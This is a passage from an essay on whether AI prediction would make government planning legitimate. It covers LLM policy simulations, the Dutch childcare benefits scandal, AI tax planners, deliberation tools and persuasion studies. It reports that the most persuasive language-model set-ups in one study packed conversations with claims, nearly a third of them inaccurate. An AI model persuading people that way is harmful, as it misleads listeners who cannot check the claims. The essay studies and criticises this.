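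*Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher score for a model that predicts which Chinese workers without regular jobs will join a pension scheme. On a scale from 0 to 1 that counts both false alarms and misses, the model scored 0.93 on people from the same survey it had learned from, and 0.75 on average in four other surveys. But its data include whether each worker had joined before, and people tend to stay in a scheme once they are in it. The test therefore shows how well the model can sort people under the existing rules, not who would leave if a ministry raised contributions.

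Most of these studies used models that are now well behind the best, and stronger ones may do better. Batistoni and colleagues think the data are the main limit, because a table of people's characteristics does not show the effect of an intervention nobody has yet tried on them. That is plausible for models that learn only from such tables, but less certain for a system that has learned a great deal about people in general. Only tests on unpublished trials could settle this.

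Tests on real policy changes are harder to build. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) asked language models and twelve people to forecast how five rule changes would affect a fact-checking system on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the changes, so the study had to estimate it statistically before scoring the forecasts. Five changes are also too few to show much about anyone's forecasting skill.

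For now, simulations are most useful for choosing which ideas to try first, as both Zhu and colleagues and *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) recommend. A government that wants to know how large an effect will be still has to try the policy on some people, and it gains more by choosing those people well than by adding a language model's predictions. In the Ghanaian trial, Batistoni and colleagues combined outcomes from 45 whole villages with the models' predictions and found no reliable gain in precision. Spreading the same number of people over 134 of the 182 villages would have improved precision as much as measuring 2.7 times as many people in whole villages.

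## Would Smith's objection survive a planner who could predict everyone?

If AI eventually overcame the limits it showed in the vaccination trials and let a government predict how every citizen would respond to every measure, Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge would lose most of its force. Smith's objections about resistance and respect would remain, because neither depends on the planner's ignorance. The farmer in the flax example bears the same burden whether or not the planner predicted it.

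A planner with perfect forecasts could use them to drop the measures that people would hate most. He could use them equally well to find people too weak to resist and put the burdens of his plan on them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Since 2005 the Dutch government has repaid part of parents' childcare costs, from a third for high-income families to 96 per cent for low-income ones. The tax authority paid in advance, later worked out what each family was entitled to, and reclaimed any overpayment. In 2013, after years of political alarm about benefit fraud, it began to use a "risk classification model" to decide whose claims its staff should check.

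According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the authority built the model by comparing correct and incorrect past applications. The model scored each new application on several dozen factors, giving higher scores to those that more closely resembled the incorrect ones. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The government later denied that this made nationality a risk factor, but the denial is hard to accept, since not being a Dutch citizen raised a parent's score.

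Every month from April 2013 to November 2019, staff received the applications with the highest scores, according to a research report published by the Eerste Kamer (2024), the upper house of parliament. According to a letter in the Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's official publications, the authority withheld payment until someone had dealt with the case. A staff member always made the decision, but the model's score came without reasons, so they knew only that it was high.

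Parents could lodge an objection or go to court, but they had little information to support their case. The authority asked them for more evidence without saying what was missing, and it consistently refused to explain its decisions. Parents could not find out how the model had scored them, so they could not challenge the score.

The authority could reclaim everything and stop future payments over a missing signature on the childcare contract or a late payment of the parent's own share. Poorer parents owed the most because they had received the most. If the authority had labelled a parent a fraudster and he owed more than €3,000, it assumed without checking that he had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let him repay in instalments. Some families lost their homes, and some marriages broke up. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

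By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for compensation and officials had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Each recognised victim receives at least €30,000, and the average award is about €40,400. Bouwmeester (2023) uses a narrower definition and estimates that the authority wrongly treated 26,000 people as deliberate frauds.

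The larger figure is disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that officials had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises the finding. The responsible minister, Sandra Palmen, rejected it in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), arguing that the surviving records show only that the authority sent a standard letter, not whether or how a parent answered. She also refused to repeat the assessments, so the dispute will probably stay unsettled.

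The government hopes to finish compensating parents by the end of 2027. In December, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) told parliament in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* that a court in The Hague had also held the state liable for harm to a victim's children. The government promised to review all cases in which victims' children had been taken into care, but according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026), it is not doing so for now.

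### Was the algorithm to blame?

The model probably played a part in only a minority of the cases. A table in the Officiële bekendmakingen appears to cover people whose claims staff examined after the model had selected them. It includes 4,451 recognised victims on childcare benefit, about a tenth of all recognised victims at the end of 2025. The true share may be higher, because officials recognised more victims after they drew up the table. But compensation also covers years before 2013, when the model did not exist.

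The authority chose other families without the model. For example, after an alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, prejudiced officials used a database to find and investigate all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. According to the same table, officials also stopped childcare benefit for 6,332 people without the ordinary precaution of sending a reminder.

Once a family was selected, what happened to it depended on the law and how officials and judges applied it. Until October 2019 the highest administrative court accepted the tax authority's view that parents who broke the rules had to repay everything. A parliamentary inquiry in 2024 blamed all three branches of the state, according to BTW Media. The model also had serious faults, since it discriminated against foreigners and helped hide the grounds for suspicion. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports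 that the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for "unlawful, discriminatory" use of data on dual nationality. But most of the harm came from rules under which a missing signature could ruin a family.

A better model could have made matters worse. If it had picked out exactly the applications that contained a mistake, it would have found more parents with a missing signature, and the authority would have demanded all their money back too. A planner who also foresaw the evictions could have spared those families, but only if he thought their homes mattered more than the rule.

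Appeals would still have a purpose even if officials could predict everyone and already knew the facts of each case, because people can also use them to dispute the rules. A parent may admit that she forgot to sign and still object that this should not cost her tens of thousands of euros. Knowing every fact about her case would not answer that objection. In Smith's terms, the authority expected parents to accommodate themselves to its rules and gave them no way to make it accommodate itself to them.

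### Taxes for simulated citizens

Designers of tax systems have always had to allow for people's responses, because people may work less or hide income when rates rise. The economist Emmanuel Saez published a well-known formula for the best rate in 2001. In the notation of Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, the rate on the next dollar at a given income is

(1 − G)/(1 − G + a·e).

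Here e measures how strongly people's taxable income responds to the tax, and a measures how quickly the number of people falls as income rises. G is the weight society gives to an extra dollar for people above that income, compared with an extra dollar for the average person. The table shows how the rate changes when a is 1.5.

| Response to tax (e) | Weight on people above this income (G) | Best rate |
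|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 25% |

A planner who could predict everyone would know e exactly. But he could not get G from a forecast of behaviour, because G is a judgment about how much one person's gain should count against another's loss. In this example, the judgment changes the rate more than the forecast does.

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to let AI design taxes. Simulated workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses, and learned by trial and error what earned them the most. At the same time, an AI planner learned which tax rates gave the best result, which the researchers defined as equality multiplied by productivity. Its schedule beat Saez's formula by about 16 per cent on this measure, even though the workers learned to lower their tax by alternating between high and low incomes.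 When paid volunteers played a simpler version of the game, the AI's schedule did only about as well as Saez's.

Karten and colleagues used a language model to play 100 workers and the planner. They drew the workers' skills from American census data and gave each worker a short biography. One is a 32-year-old technology company founder who feels that higher taxes punish success. The workers choose how many hours to work, and after they have had time to adjust, the planner changes the rates in the seven federal tax brackets. All the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares.

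The AI planner's schedule raised welfare by 93 per cent compared with actual American rates. The researchers also tuned a Saez schedule by trial, starting from the AI's own, and it raised welfare by 114 per cent. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports a simulation in which a language model outperformed Saez's formula and the other tax systems tested.

The gain of 93 per cent depends heavily on how Karten and colleagues defined welfare. They divided each worker's wellbeing by his income, so the same improvement counts ten times as much for someone earning $20,000 as for someone earning $200,000. They also subtracted a penalty whenever the language model simulating a worker rated him dissatisfied with his taxes. One entrepreneur is satisfied because he keeps at least 65 per cent of his next dollar and pays less than 25 per cent overall. The planner can therefore score well by meeting limits that were made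 up for simulated people. The workers also cannot emigrate or hide income.

Karten and colleagues also let workers elect the planner. In a society of three workers, two kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off. The planner could predict everyone's reactions reasonably well and still treat one person badly, because he needed only two votes.

### Finding terms that people accept

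AI can also help people settle their own terms. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). They named their system the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought rules are legitimate if everyone affected could accept them in free discussion.

British participants in small groups each wrote down their opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted several statements that the group might accept, and another model predicted how each member would rank them. The system showed the group the most promising drafts. The members ranked these and criticised the winner, which the system then revised.

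More than 5,700 people took part in the experiments. Participants preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator 56 per cent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The revised statements gave the minority's criticisms more weight than its share of the group. The result also held among a further 200 or so people chosen to resemble the British population. But the human mediators were not professionals, and nobody had to live under the statements, so agreeing had no practical consequences for the participants.

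In early 2025 the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, tried something similar on a larger scale. Nearly 8,000 residents proposed ideas for the area's future and voted on one another's, and software from Google's Jigsaw unit used AI to summarise the results. More than half of the roughly 4,000 ideas had the support of at least 80 per cent of those who voted on them. This is evidence that residents will use such a system, but it doesn't show that the system produces better decisions, because the participants were self-selected and there was no comparison group.

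Like the Habermas Machine, Smith's humane reformer looks for terms that people can accept and changes his proposal when they object. But he has convictions and tries to win people over by "reason and persuasion", while the machine has no policy to promote. It is closer to a clerk who helps Solon find out which laws the Athenians would accept. Somebody still has to choose the question, and a government that asked people only how to carry out its plan could get sincere agreement without asking whether they wanted the plan.

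The machine predicts each person's ranking before asking for it, and planners would still have a reason to ask even if its predictions were more accurate. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave one when he wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". A surgeon who is certain that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask her. He may rely on a prediction if she is unconscious, but citizens can usually answer for themselves. Asking also lets them change their minds, or refuse simply because the decision is theirs. A planner who acts on predicted consent takes that decision away from them, even if he does exactly what they would have chosen.

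### Changing what people want

A planner who understood people well enough could change what they want so that their principles of motion matched his laws. If he persuaded the farmer that ten acres of flax was ideal, the farmer would plant that much gladly, and the burden in the model would fall to zero.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, measured how far AI can shift opinions. In three experiments, nearly 77,000 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. The researchers also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

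Talking with a model changed people's opinions roughly 40 to 50 per cent more than reading a short message by the same model. Between a third and two-fifths of the change remained a month later. The most persuasive set-up moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and those who had disagreed at first by 26 points. Further training for persuasiveness increased the effect by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions by up to 27 per cent.

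Tailoring the conversation to the individual made a difference of less than one point. This suggests that knowing a lot about each citizen may help a persuader less than many people fear, although the models had only a few facts about each person. The models persuaded people mainly by packing their messages with information, and the most persuasive set-ups were also less accurate. In the most persuasive one, nearly a third of the claims were inaccurate. The participants were paid, and most people would not discuss policy with a government's chatbot for ten minutes without a reason.

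Smith did not think persuasion was suspect in itself. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* he calls the desire to persuade "one of the strongest of all our natural desires". He also wanted the state to help pay for parish schools, partly because educated people are better at seeing through "the interested complaints of faction and sedition" and less likely to oppose the government without good reason. So he was willing for a government to influence its citizens' principles of motion. But such schooling makes people better at judging what anyone, including the government, tells them.

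Philosophers disagree about where persuasion turns into manipulation. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation in 2019 as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. A conversation full of false statistics may not fit this definition, because the listener can see every argument. It still wrongs him, because he cannot check dozens of claims in a few minutes and the speaker does not care whether they are true. A better test of a planner is whether he gives people reasons he believes, and whether he would change his plan if they gave him better ones. Smith's humane reformer passes because he accepts that he may fail to persuade them. The party leaders who become "the dupes of their own sophistry" believe their own reasons, but they fail the test because they would not change their plan for better ones.

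The test is harder to apply to a planner who says only true things but can predict which ones, in which order, will persuade each person. An honest advocate also selects his facts, and Smith advised writers on how to rouse public spirit in an indifferent reader. But somebody else can tell the listener the facts the advocate left out, which protects him. So the same technique is much more dangerous when a government that has silenced its opponents uses it than when both sides in an election do.

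Changing people's wishes also undermines Smith's test of a government, the happiness of its people. If a planner has taught people to be happy with whatever he does, their happiness no longer shows that he chose well. They may really be happier, but according to the argument from respect, he has made his own judgment the standard of right and wrong more completely than any prince could, because nobody is left to disagree.

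### Can a private company be a man of system?

Companies that design platforms and AI models also make rules for very large numbers of people. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig open their essay with quotations from Hayek and from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said the AI industry is "building a brain for the world". They also mention writers on the left who see large corporations as evidence that planning can work. Their comparison is between companies and Hayek's planner, and it applies to Smith's reformer only where a company imposes its design on people who object to it.

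Danzig (2022) thinks in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* that the line between companies and governments matters less than it seems. Markets, bureaucracies and machines all reduce people to a few inputs, such as prices or entries on a form, and look for patterns in them. Bureaucracies usually get this information by requiring it, markets by enticing people to give it, and machines by scavenging it. Danzig describes Uber as a hybrid of the three. He expects the most pressing problems to come from how bureaucracies and markets use machine intelligence.

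The obvious reply is that users can leave. A person who dislikes an app can delete it, and a company that misjudges its customers loses money, so even a conceited designer has to accommodate his users or go out of business. Smith's prince is dangerous because his subjects cannot easily leave. On this view, a company can plan every detail of its own product without becoming a man of system, just as a restaurant can refuse to alter its menu.

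This is a good reply when leaving is easy and the alternatives are different. It is weaker for a driver whose whole city books rides through one app, or for someone whose friends all use one network. It does not help people who never signed up, such as a tenant whose landlord screens applicants with a company's software. And if one company could predict exactly how much each user would tolerate before leaving, it could always stop just short of that point.

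Smith knew of a private company whose customers could not leave, the East India Company, which held a monopoly on British trade with Asia and ruled much of Bengal. In *The Wealth of Nations* he called government by an exclusive company of merchants "perhaps, the worst of all governments for any country whatever". The Company sought profit and had no ideal plan, so it was not strictly a man of system. But Smith did not think private ownership made its power over the people of Bengal any safer.
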